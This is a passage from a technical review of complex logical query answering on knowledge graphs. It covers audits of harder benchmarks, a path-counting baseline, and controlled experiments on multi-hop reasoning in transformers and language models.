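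Scores are far lower on the new sets, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, than on the old ones. QTO's score on 3i queries falls from 54.6 on FB15k-237 to 10.1 on FB15k-237+H, and no model scores highest on a majority of query structures in the new sets. Gregucci and colleagues reused the models they had tested on the old sets without retraining them. They also kept the old settings, which they or the models' developers had chosen for queries that mostly had only one missing fact. CQD kept only eight candidates at each step of a 3p query on FB15k-237, which may be too few when every step has to be predicted. Retuning the models might recover part of the loss.

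#### Balanced answers, unbalanced averages

The new sets are less balanced than their construction suggests. The next table breaks down the 2p scores on FB15k-237+H. The last column is the unweighted mean of the two groups, roughly the score an equal mixture of answers should give.

| Model | One missing | Both missing | Published average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
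| UltraQuery | 9.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| CQD | 7.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| CQD-Hybrid | 15.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| ConE | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| QTO | 14.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| CLMPT | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

For all seven models, the published average matches one that gives answers with one missing fact a weight of about 10 per cent instead of 50. The sampling procedure probably explains this. One-missing answers are so common that a few queries fill the quota of 10,000 for them. After that, the program keeps only the rare full-inference answers, which come from many different queries. MRR averages over queries, so the full-inference answers get most of the weight.

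The headline scores on the harder sets are therefore close to full-inference scores, and the weighting affects which model ranks first. CLMPT has the highest published average on 2p but would rank sixth of seven if the groups were weighted equally. Anyone using these sets should report the groups separately, as Gregucci and colleagues do in their appendix.

### Ranking answers by counting

A score of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained method would achieve. The counting method of Brunink and colleagues is a form of query relaxation, a database technique that drops conditions from a query until it has enough matches. Here is how it could rank cities for "In which cities does Ada work?" on a larger invented graph, where both facts linking Ada to Lyon are missing:

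1. Replace the anchor, Ada, with a variable, and count the paths from any person through any employer to each city.
2. Where cities tie, keep only the last relation and count everything located in each of them.
3. Where cities still tie, count all the facts that point to each of them.

| City | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 12 | 60 | |
| Turin | 12 | 45 | |
| Oslo | 7 | | |
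| Bergen | 2 | 20 | 310 |
| Nice | 2 | 20 | 280 |

The ranking is Lyon, Turin, Oslo, Bergen, Nice. Lyon comes first even though the method uses no information about Ada, and the ranking would be the same for Bruno or anyone else. If a trained model scores no better than this method, information about the person in the question has not improved its rankings on average.

The table shows how counting and the five learned models scored on FB15k-237+H.

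| Structure | Counting | GNN-QE | UltraQuery | CQD | ConE | QTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 31.5 | 42.8 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 46.7 |
| 2p | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 3p | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 2i | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 3i | 5.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| pi | 1.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ip | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 13.5 |

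On 3p, only GNN-QE beats counting, and by just 0.1. Brunink and colleagues relaxed at most two relations to save memory, which put counting at a disadvantage on 3p. On 1p, the learned models lead by 9 to 15 points, but counting still reaches two thirds of the best score. Much of the apparent success at link prediction may therefore come from a preference for common answers.

The learned models do better on structures with intersections. Across the three harder sets, they beat counting in 51 of 60 comparisons on 2i, 3i, pi and ip, but in only 6 of 15 on 3p. Some leads are large, such as GNN-QE's 26.5 against counting's 1.0 on 3i in ICEWS18+H. Counting is weak on intersections because it discards the names of the anchors, and several named anchors together can pick out a few entities. Brunink and colleagues correctly conclude that learned models do not consistently outperform relaxation, but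 the cases where they fall short are mostly long chains or involve the weaker models on NELL995+H and ICEWS18+H.

#### Do the models just count?

Equal scores on 3p could mean that the trained models have in effect learned to count paths. To test this, Brunink and colleagues compared the entities ranked highest by counting with those ranked highest by UltraQuery, ConE and QTO. They measured overlap as the number of entities in both lists divided by the number in either, so two top-ten lists with five entities in common would score 5/15, or 33 per cent. For 1p on FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, the overlap reached 60 to 80 per cent on long lists. It was much lower for structures such as 2i, 3p and pi. On complex queries, then, the models usually rank different entities highest than counting does, even when their rankings are no more accurate.

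Brunink and colleagues also tested whether counting and QTO complement each other. For every query, an oracle with access to the correct answers chose whichever method scored higher. On FB15k-237+H, these choices scored 35 per cent higher than QTO alone on 2p (7.1 against 5.3) and 45 per cent higher on 3p (5.6 against 3.8). On NELL995+H, the gains were 51 per cent on 2i and 39 per cent on 3i.

These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because an oracle can never do worse than either method and its score rises with chance differences as well as real ones. Suppose two methods each rank the correct answer first on a random 10 per cent of queries and score close to zero on the rest. The oracle would then succeed on 19 per cent, although the methods differ only by chance. A fairer comparison would also let the oracle choose between two copies of QTO with separately trained link predictors.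 Brunink and colleagues describe their oracle as an upper bound and suggest a practical version, which would use counting when it produces few ties and a learned model otherwise.

### What the audits mean for transformers

Both audits concern answers that depend on missing facts. Gregucci and colleagues set aside training-graph answers, which depend on no missing facts, as trivial. They are trivial for a system that can search the graph, but a sequence transformer has to recall and combine the facts itself. Training-graph answers therefore still test a transformer, and the audits don't undermine the advantage of relative over absolute positional encodings on them. A counting baseline would still be useful, because common entities are often correct answers here too.

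Zheng and colleagues withheld facts in the same proportions, so most of the transformers' missing-fact answers probably lack only one fact as well, although neither audit examined their queries. The missing-fact scores should therefore not be read as a measure of long chains of guesses. But a query with one missing fact reduces to link prediction only for a system that already has the other facts. If only the location of Rhône University is missing, a transformer still has to recall where Ada works and connect this with a guess about the university. An answer with one missing fact can therefore still test whether a model combines facts properly, with less noise than an answer that needs three guesses.

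Neither audit included a sequence encoder, so the results don't show how a sequence transformer would handle unseen structures in the harder sets. The closest model to one is CLMPT, but its transformer only combines messages at each node, and the query graph determines where the messages go. Gregucci and colleagues left the ten BetaE training structures unchanged, so 4p and 4i are new to the models trained on complex queries. The table compares 4p with 3p, which was in training, on FB15k-237+H.

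| Model | 3p, one missing | 4p, one missing | 3p, all missing | 4p, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 16.2 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| ConE | 10.1 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| CLMPT | 8.3 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

With one missing fact, none of the three models does noticeably worse on the longer, unseen chain, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results for LogicE. When every fact is missing, the scores on the two structures are also similar, but both are so low that a failure to generalise would be hard to detect. A test of a sequence transformer on 4p would need the same breakdown by number of missing facts.

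Later work has only partly adopted the harder sets. Abbasi and Heindorf tested their explanations on both the old and the new versions of FB15k-237 and NELL995. *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* also uses both versions to test its model, LVSA, which trains on only four structures (1p, 2p, 3p and 2in). The 4p and 4i queries therefore also test LVSA on structures it wasn't trained on, though it computes a vector for each variable in turn instead of reading the query as a string.

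Two methods from 2026 rely on older benchmarks. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* uses EFOk-CQA and a new set of queries with up to three free variables, built on the standard graphs. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* lets a user add preferences to a query, such as for drugs similar to ibuprofen. It shares two authors with the counting study but uses Ren and Leskovec's 14 structures, for which a benchmark of such preferences already existed.

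## Controlled experiments on multi-hop reasoning over invented facts

It is hard to trace why a transformer answers a query over FB15k-237 wrongly, because it trained on millions of queries and nobody has counted how often each fact served as the first, second or third step of a chain. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and entities. The researchers know every fact and combination in the training set and can choose which to leave out. Because they draw the facts at random, a model cannot reach a correct answer by guessing what is plausible. They can also examine the vectors inside the model to find where it looks up each fact.

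These experiments cover much less logic than the benchmarks. Nearly all the questions are chains of hops from one anchor to one correct answer, like 2p and 3p queries, with no "and", "or" or "not".

### Combined facts and isolated facts

Most of this work uses a set-up from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 outgoing relations to random entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two facts that share an entity form a two-hop question. For example, WorksAt(Ada, Fjord University) and LocatedIn(Fjord University, Oslo) give the question "Ada, WorksAt, LocatedIn", whose answer is Oslo. The shared entity, Fjord University, is called the bridge and doesn't appear in the question.

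The model trains on all 40,000 single facts. Of these, 95 per cent also appear in two-hop training questions (combined facts), while the model learns the other 5 per cent only on their own (isolated facts). The papers call isolated facts "out-of-distribution", but unlike the missing facts in knowledge graph benchmarks, they are in the training data. Every test answer follows from facts in the training data, so the tests measure entailment in the strict sense.

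In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model similar to GPT-2 on 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for every combined fact. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99 per cent of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions about combined facts had not passed 9.2 per cent. They kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100 per cent. Such delayed improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. On two-hop questions about isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

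The model generalises sooner when it is trained on more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed had no such effect. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved in the same way.

### Two lookups in different layers

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the trained model answers. The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and reads off the word it would predict. Causal tracing replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from another question and checks whether the final answer changes.

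Both methods pointed to the same two-step process. By layer 5, the vector at the WorksAt position encodes the bridge, Fjord University. Layers 5 to 8 then combine the bridge with LocatedIn to find Oslo. Each layer has its own weights, so the model needs one copy of its facts in the lower layers for first hops and another in the upper layers for second hops. Training does not push the model to store isolated facts in the upper layers, so on a question about them it still finds the bridge but has no copy of the second fact in those layers.

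The two copies also help to explain grokking. A model that memorises every training answer must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items. A model that chains facts must store the 40,000 facts and their second copies, at most 78,000 items in total. Memorising comes first because it is quicker to learn, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favours chaining because it requires less storage. Having more questions per fact increases the number of items to memorise but hardly changes the number needed for chaining, which fits the effect of the ratio. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, which is consistent with this explanation.

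#### Comparing two entities

The same kind of transformer succeeded with isolated facts when the task was comparison. Wang and colleagues trained it on single facts about attributes, such as a person's age, and on comparisons, such as whether Ada is younger than Bruno. It learned to compare entities correctly even when their ages had never been used in a training comparison, though this again required grokking.

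Comparing two people's ages is different because neither lookup depends on the other's result. The question names both people, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages at once, and the upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact is enough. The model therefore fails on two-hop questions because it needs the result of one lookup to begin the next, not because it is generally unable to combine isolated facts.

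In a harder version, the researchers left some entities' attribute values out of training and included only comparisons between these entities and others. The model then compared pairs of such entities with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against about 33 per cent for guessing. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons, although it was never trained to state them.

### The role of a fact in training

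The original test used either two combined facts or two isolated ones. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also tested pairs containing one of each.

| First hop | Second hop | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Succeeds after long training |
| Isolated | Combined | Succeeds later still |
| Combined | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

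The model first memorised the training set, then learned to answer new questions about combined facts, and finally to use isolated facts as first hops. In a three-hop version, isolated facts again worked only as first hops.

Ye and colleagues then removed some facts from only one position in the training questions. For example, if the training set includes LocatedIn(Fjord University, Oslo) on its own and as the first hop of longer questions, but never as a second hop, the model fails on every new question that needs it as a second hop. It still handles the fact as a first hop and answers other questions as well as before. The model also learned to use a fact as a second hop earlier when more training questions used it that way. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original failure because the removed facts still appeared in multi-hop questions and were missing from only one position.

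First hops are easier because a decoder cannot use later tokens. When it reaches WorksAt in "Ada, WorksAt, LocatedIn", its vectors are the same as for the single-fact question "Ada, WorksAt", so training on single facts also trains first hops. It does not train second hops in this way. Ye and colleagues therefore call the success with isolated first hops "illusory". That word is too strong, because the answers are correct, but the success shows less about chaining than it seems to. The model also used isolated facts as first hops when 80 per cent of all facts were combined, but not when 50 or 30 per cent were.

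#### Training the second role directly

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same failure and examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. By layer 5, the model has computed the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. A linear formula predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. The researchers then gave only the upper layers further training, using isolated facts presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on both failing kinds of question rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop questions.

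Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, had similar success by changing only the training data. They showed the model each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | Ada | WorksAt | LocatedIn | Oslo |
| Single fact | Fjord University | LocatedIn | | Oslo |
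| Shifted single fact | placeholder | Fjord University | LocatedIn | Oslo |

The shifted fact puts Fjord University where the model stores the bridge entity, and LocatedIn where it performs the second lookup. On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, an ordinary eight-layer transformer's accuracy on isolated facts rose from almost zero to 100%.

The shift worked only when the combined facts also appeared in the shifted form. When Venuto and Venuto shifted only the isolated facts, the model still failed on them. Shifting only some of the isolated facts gave partial success. Without any two-hop training questions, the model could not answer two-hop questions even about the other facts. A fact can therefore become usable as a second hop without appearing in a chain, but only if it appears in a form it shares with facts that do appear in chains. The model succeeded completely only on the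 smaller, denser graph. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy had begun to rise but was still incomplete when training ended.

### How much training longer chains need

Most of the experiments so far stop at two hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on chains of two, three and four hops over the same invented facts. They counted a task as learned when accuracy on new questions passed 80 per cent. The table covers the larger of their two datasets, which has 500 entities and 20 relations. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

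| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | None tried | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop requires about ten times as many training questions. With one million four-hop training questions, the model answered 6.3 per cent of new ones correctly, but with two million it answered all of them correctly. The number of possible questions grows even faster with each hop, so the model needs to see a smaller share of them. After training on one in eight of the four-hop questions, it could answer the rest.

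The number of training questions needed depends mainly on how many relation sequences are possible. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains, although every answer still required four facts.

The order of training also matters. A curriculum that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Even with the 132,000 shorter questions included, the total was less than an eighth of the original. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little.

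#### More hops need more layers

Probing the four-hop model showed that it retrieves the intermediate entities in order, starting with the first in the lowest layers. Longer chains should therefore need deeper models. On the smaller dataset, a three-layer model correctly answered 96 per cent of two-hop questions, 55 per cent of three-hop questions and 38 per cent of four-hop questions. With five layers, the figures were 100, 100 and 95 per cent. Zheng and colleagues' chains have at most three relations, so they may be too short to show this effect of depth.

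Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. A model with L layers, H attention heads, vectors of length d and p bits of precision can answer k-hop questions over every set of relations only if

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The questions name all the relations before the starting entity, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The tokens from the entity onwards can receive information about the relations only through attention, which can carry at most 4LpdH bits. If that is too few to distinguish all the possible chains, the model must confuse some of them. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity.

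For a model of the size used in the experiments (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore has no practical effect on chains of four hops, and the evidence that these chains need more layers is experimental.

The entities in this study form five tiers, each fact leads from one tier to the next, and every question starts at the bottom. Each fact therefore always appears at the same hop, so the study does not test whether a model can use a fact at a new position in the chain.

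### Transformers that reuse their layers

If upper layers fail because they have no copy of a fact, one solution is to give them the same weights as the lower layers. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the last four layers of their model identical to the first four. The model then learned to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, though much later than it learned to answer questions about combined ones.

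*Loop, Think, & Generalize* studies such looped transformers in more detail. The model passes its vectors through the same four layers several times, so every pass can use the same stored facts. On the 2,000-entity graph, the model never succeeded on isolated facts with a single pass. It succeeded after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, scored zero no matter how long it trained.

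#### More hops than in training

A looped model can also make extra passes at test time, which might let it follow longer chains. The paper's experiment on this used 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with two-hop questions and added a hop each time the model reached 95 per cent accuracy on new questions.

After training on chains of up to 12 hops, a model trained with six passes could follow chains of up to 14 hops when allowed more passes, and one trained with eight could follow chains of up to 19. A model whose number of passes varied between two and eight during training also reached 19. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not go beyond the chain lengths seen in training.

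The model with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four-hop questions, but very few more to progress from four hops to 19. It seems to have learned a reasoning step that it could repeat, which is good evidence of a general rule.

Too many passes make the model less confident in correct answers and eventually lower its accuracy, a problem called overthinking. The results also depend on the initial weights, some of which the researchers set to zero to keep training stable. Without this, five runs of the five-pass model that differed only in their random seed behaved very differently, and one gained nothing from extra passes.

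An earlier version of the experiment also gave a misleading result. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80, but replacing vectors inside the model showed that its answers depended mostly on the last few relations in the question. In that graph, the same relation could lead from several entities to the same place, and two chains that meet stay together if their remaining relations are the same, so the starting point hardly matters after many hops. The researchers therefore rebuilt the graph so that each relation leads every entity to a different destination and chains never merge. Chains in real knowledge graphs merge because, for example, many people work in the same few cities. This may be one reason Brunink and colleagues' counting method, which ignores the anchor, did so well on 3p.

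#### When looping is not enough

Zhang and Chen (2026) later found no benefit from looping alone. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, they created two separate graphs and trained a looped transformer on single facts from both, but on two-hop sentences from only one. With two or four two-hop sentences per fact, the model correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of two-hop questions about the other graph.

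The successful looped models had trained on more two-hop questions, about 6.8 per fact in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* and 12.6 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. That may explain the difference, but the test was also harder because the second graph's entities appeared in no other chains. In the earlier experiments, the entities in an isolated fact still appeared in other chains.

Zhang and Chen improved the looped model by replacing its internal vector for the bridge, after the first pass, with the ordinary token vector of the entity it predicts. The second lookup then receives Fjord University in the same form as when a question names it. The best version raised accuracy on the second graph to about 99 per cent.

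That result came from training the model only to predict answers. Language models are trained to predict every token in a text, and when Zhang and Chen trained their model this way, accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average and then fell to 49 per cent by the end of training. The model could still recall both facts and find the bridge, but it increasingly failed at the second hop. Zheng and colleagues train only on answers, so this decline is more of a concern for language models than for their transformers.

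### What this implies for knowledge graph queries

Training on many query structures may work partly by showing the model each fact in each role, so some of the success on unseen structures could come without a general rule for projection. This is an inference, because none of the controlled experiments used knowledge graph benchmarks. Besides one-hop queries, Zheng and colleagues' training set has 2p queries that use facts as second hops, 3p queries that use them as third hops, and ip and inp queries that use them after an intersection. The unseen structure in2p needs LocatedIn(Fjord University, Oslo) as the last step of a chain, and the model may already have seen the fact in that role.

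On FB15k-237, most facts have probably served as second hops during training, though some far more often than others. The training set has almost 300,000 2p queries for about 270,000 facts, and a single 2p query can use dozens of facts because it follows every matching link.

Coverage of roles cannot be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues trained the absolute and relative transformers on the same queries, so their facts appeared in the same roles, yet the two models' scores on unseen structures differ by 17 points. A new role may also cause problems other than a missing copy. LogicE uses the same projection module for every hop, yet it needed two-hop training to follow chains well. In LogicE, as in Zhang and Chen's looped model, the form in which the bridge reaches the second lookup seems to matter.

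The results on invented facts come mostly from decoders, whereas Zheng and colleagues' main models are encoders. In an encoder, the vector for WorksAt can include information from the rest of the query from the first layer onwards, so training on single facts may not automatically help even with first hops. The comparison task also suggests that intersections need less coverage than chains. A 2i query names both anchors, so a model can look up both facts at once. Consistent with this, StarQE handled intersections much better than 2p chains after one-hop training.

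The removal experiment of Ye and colleagues could be adapted to test the idea on a real knowledge graph:

1. Choose a small random set of training facts, together with their inverses, and keep all the one-hop queries about them.
2. Remove every training query that uses one of these facts as a second or later hop. Removing only the affected answers would not work, because the loss would then treat correct answers as wrong.
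3. Train a second model on the full training set minus an equal number of randomly chosen queries from each structure.
4. Compare the two models on training-graph answers that can be reached only by using a chosen fact as a later hop, both in 2p and in unseen structures such as in2p.

The set of chosen facts must be very small. If the experimenters choose 5 per cent of all facts, as in the experiments on invented facts, a query that uses 40 facts as later hops has only a 13 per cent chance of containing none of the chosen ones. If they choose 0.1 per cent, the chance is 96 per cent.

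If coverage of roles matters, the first model should do much worse than the second on these answers and about as well on others. If the two models do equally well, the transformer can use a stored fact in a role that fact never had in training, which would be strong evidence that it has learned a general rule for projection. A third model could train on the chosen facts as later hops in 2p queries but in no other structure. If it could use them in in2p, training in one structure would be enough to make a fact usable in others, and the other training structures would have to help in some other way.

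## Logical problems stated in text, and large language models

Most of the transformers discussed so far had to store their facts in their weights. Other experiments put the facts in the prompt, the text given to the model. For the running example, the prompt would list who won the Prize, who was born in Rome, who works where and where each university is, and then ask for the cities. Because the prompt includes Rhône University's location, a model that leaves out Lyon either failed to use that fact or combined the facts wrongly. The error can't come from failing to store the location in its weights.

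Pre-training gives researchers less control than they had in earlier experiments. A large language model first trains on a vast amount of general text, and nobody can list the logical patterns in that text. The text almost certainly contains many questions with the in2p structure. Deleting a fact from a knowledge graph also doesn't ensure that the model hasn't seen it, because the model may have learned it from a web page. Researchers who want a controlled test therefore usually generate problems about invented people and vary something measurable, such as the number of proof steps or the wording.

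### Proofs deeper than those in training

In *Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts*, Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2023) built 384,000 questions from a description logic, a formal language for defining concepts. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has "someone", "only", "at least" and "at most". A typical rule is "All people that admire someone furry are smart". A program generates up to 14 rules and 12 facts, a conventional reasoner works out what follows from them, and templates turn everything into English. The model must classify a statement as true, false or unknown. Unlike in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, an unstated fact counts as unknown rather than false.

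The depth of a question is the smallest number of rules and facts needed to answer it, and a statement already in the text has depth 0. Poulis and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer, DeBERTaV3-large, on questions up to a given depth and tested it on deeper ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with italics marking depths absent from training.

| Deepest training questions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
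|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | *73.1* | *71.3* | *77.6* | *76.5* |
| 2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | *99.5* | *84.5* | *83.5* |
| 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | *99.5* | *98.5* |
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Training on questions up to depth 3 is almost enough to answer questions at depth 5. The model trained only up to depth 1 does much worse, but it is no worse at depth 5 than at depth 2, so its errors do not simply accumulate with each step. Its scores are also less impressive than they look, because the answer to every question in these columns is either true or false, and a model that guessed between the two would score 50.

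Accuracy was at least 98.9 per cent at all four levels of sentence complexity, but each model had trained on the level it was tested on. These results show that a transformer can learn to handle complicated sentences when it trains on them, but do not show whether one trained only on simpler sentences could do the same.

Replacing names and adjectives with symbols such as a3 and C2 left accuracy at 95.3 per cent. When Poulis and colleagues also replaced everyday phrases with technical ones, such as "is subsumed by" for "if ... then", accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent. On ProofWriter, an older set of similar problems, the model was right on about 95 per cent of true and false statements but on only 50.8 per cent of unknown ones. The researchers suspect that the model learned to answer "unknown" whenever the words were unfamiliar, because their own unknown statements used randomly chosen words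 that often did not appear in the rules and facts.

The model also answered 24 of 29 simple handwritten test questions correctly. Given "Anne is red and green", it correctly accepted "Anne is red" and "Anne is green" but answered "unknown" to "Anne is red or green", which is one of the simplest inferences in logic. A model can therefore score 99.7 per cent on its own test set without having learned what "or" means in general.

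### More people, more conditions, more noise

Another way to make a problem larger is to add people. In *Identifying the limits of transformers when performing model-checking with natural language*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2023) gave transformers a complete description of a small world, including who is an actor, who is happy and who loves whom. The model had to decide whether a sentence such as "Some actors love every scholar" was true in that world. Because the description is complete, "not" has a definite meaning and the model does not need to guess any facts.

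The training worlds had at most four people and eight properties or relations. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, T5-large, on worlds with either four more people or four more properties or relations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Kind of sentence | As in training | Four more properties or relations | Four more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantifier ("Every musician is an artist") | 99.8 | 95.9 | 76.1 |
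| With a relative clause ("who are not happy") | 99.3 | 98.9 | 73.3 |
| With a verb linking two people | 81.8 | 80.3 | 55.6 |
| With a pronoun ("who hate him") | 77.7 | 76.6 | 49.9 |

Extra people matter a great deal because checking "every musician" means checking each person, while extra properties and relations hardly matter because the model can ignore those that the sentence doesn't mention. The researchers suggest that the model finds the relevant parts of the description but doesn't carry out the full check. Both changes add text, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

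*Unravelling the Logic* (Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, used problems that require arithmetic as well as logic. The task was to decide whether a set of sentences could all be true together. For example, if at most 25 doctors and at most 35 non-doctors are artists, there can be no more than 60 artists, so the sentence "at least 100 engineers are artists" cannot also be true. Nearly every set is consistent when there are few sentences per noun, and nearly every set contains a contradiction when there are many. To keep models from using this ratio to guess the answer, the researchers fixed it at a level where 40 to 60 per cent of the sets were consistent.

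They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL (three billion parameters) and Gemma-2b (two billion) on 130,000 problems with 5 to 12 nouns and numbers from 10 to 50. The table shows accuracy on the original kind of problem and on several variations.

| Test | Flan-T5-XL | Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| New professions | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| Symbols in place of nouns | 73.9 | 50.6 |
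| Numbers from 100 to 500 | 85.3 | 79.1 |
| Numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 | 83.5 | 76.2 |
| Numbers from 100 to 5,000 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| 13 to 16 nouns | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| Irrelevant sentences, length as in training | 73.4 | 69.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences, longer than in training | 70.8 | 68.2 |

From the results for numbers, the researchers conclude that the models probably give too much weight to the first digit. Comparing first digits usually gives the right order between 100 and 500, where every number has three digits. Between 100 and 5,000, the same method would wrongly rank 400 above 1,000, and accuracy is lowest in that range.

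Irrelevant sentences hurt performance more than extra nouns do, even when the text is no longer than the training texts. These sentences come from a second problem that shares no nouns with the first, so they should not normally affect the answer. They could if several "at most" sentences together limited the size of the whole population, but such cases are probably rare.

In Richardson and Sabharwal's *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021), accuracy also fell on problems larger than those used in training, but transformers trained on problems with 12 variables stayed far above chance on problems with 30. According to the paper, success depends critically on how experimenters sample the training problems.

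### Language models answering from memory

In *CLR-Fact*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested language models on knowledge graph queries written in plain English, without supplying any facts. For each of 26 query structures, they generated 100 questions from FB15k-237 and 100 from PrimeKG, a medical graph. The eight models, of which GPT-4o was the newest, predate today's reasoning models, so their scores are of historical interest.

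Each model's score was the percentage of its first ten answers that were correct entities. On FB15k-237, GPT-4o scored 39.6 on questions whose last operation was a union, 38.4 for projection, 28.4 for intersection and 25.0 for negation. It averaged 32.3 on this graph and 18.0 on the medical graph, where it had presumably learned fewer of the facts.

To isolate the last operation, *CLR-Fact* also tested the two halves of each "and" or "or" question separately. On "and" questions, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 48.0 on the halves but only 24.6 on the whole. On "or" questions, its average dropped from 38.2 to 30.4. The paper concludes that the models were good at "or" but struggled with "and".

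The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. Suppose 50 people meet one condition and 40 meet the other, but only four meet both. A perfect model would score 100 on each condition alone but 40 on the intersection, because the measure divides the number of correct answers by ten even when only four exist. A union has at least as many answers as either condition alone, so its maximum score is never lower.

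Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, helped most on questions that combined the most kinds of logical operator. On FB15k-237, it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 3.0 points on questions with one kind of operator and raised it by 14.9 on questions with all four. On negation, the score rose from 10.6 to 24.3, so the model could evidently handle negation better than its direct answers suggested. However, the prompts included four worked examples, which also showed the model how to carry out each operation.

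The choice of examples also affected the scores. With ordinary prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 27.1 when the examples resembled the question and 22.1 when they were as different from it as possible. The prompt can therefore make a query structure more or less familiar, whatever the training data contained.

### What retrieval and decomposition supply

Other systems look up relevant facts in the graph and add them to the prompt. *Improving Complex Reasoning over Knowledge Graph with Logic-Aware Curriculum Tuning* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces LACT, which fine-tunes the language model Llama 2 on such prompts. The training answers split each query into simple subqueries before giving the result, and harder query structures became more common as training went on. The table shows missing-fact MRRs on FB15k-237 for LACT, for QTO, the exact search method with fixed logic, and for LARK,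 which prompts a language model without fine-tuning it.

| Method | 1p | Nine structures without "not" | Five with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTO | 49.0 | 33.5 | 15.5 |
| LARK | 73.6 | 50.7 | 10.6 |
| LACT | 76.5 | 57.0 | 21.9 |

Both language models lead QTO by about 25 points or more on one-hop questions, which don't require combining facts. Much of their advantage must therefore come from predicting single facts better. FB15k-237 is about films, celebrities and places, so Llama 2's pre-training data may well have included many of the "missing" facts. Questions with negation give a better indication of what fine-tuning adds, since LARK scores below QTO on them and LACT scores above it.

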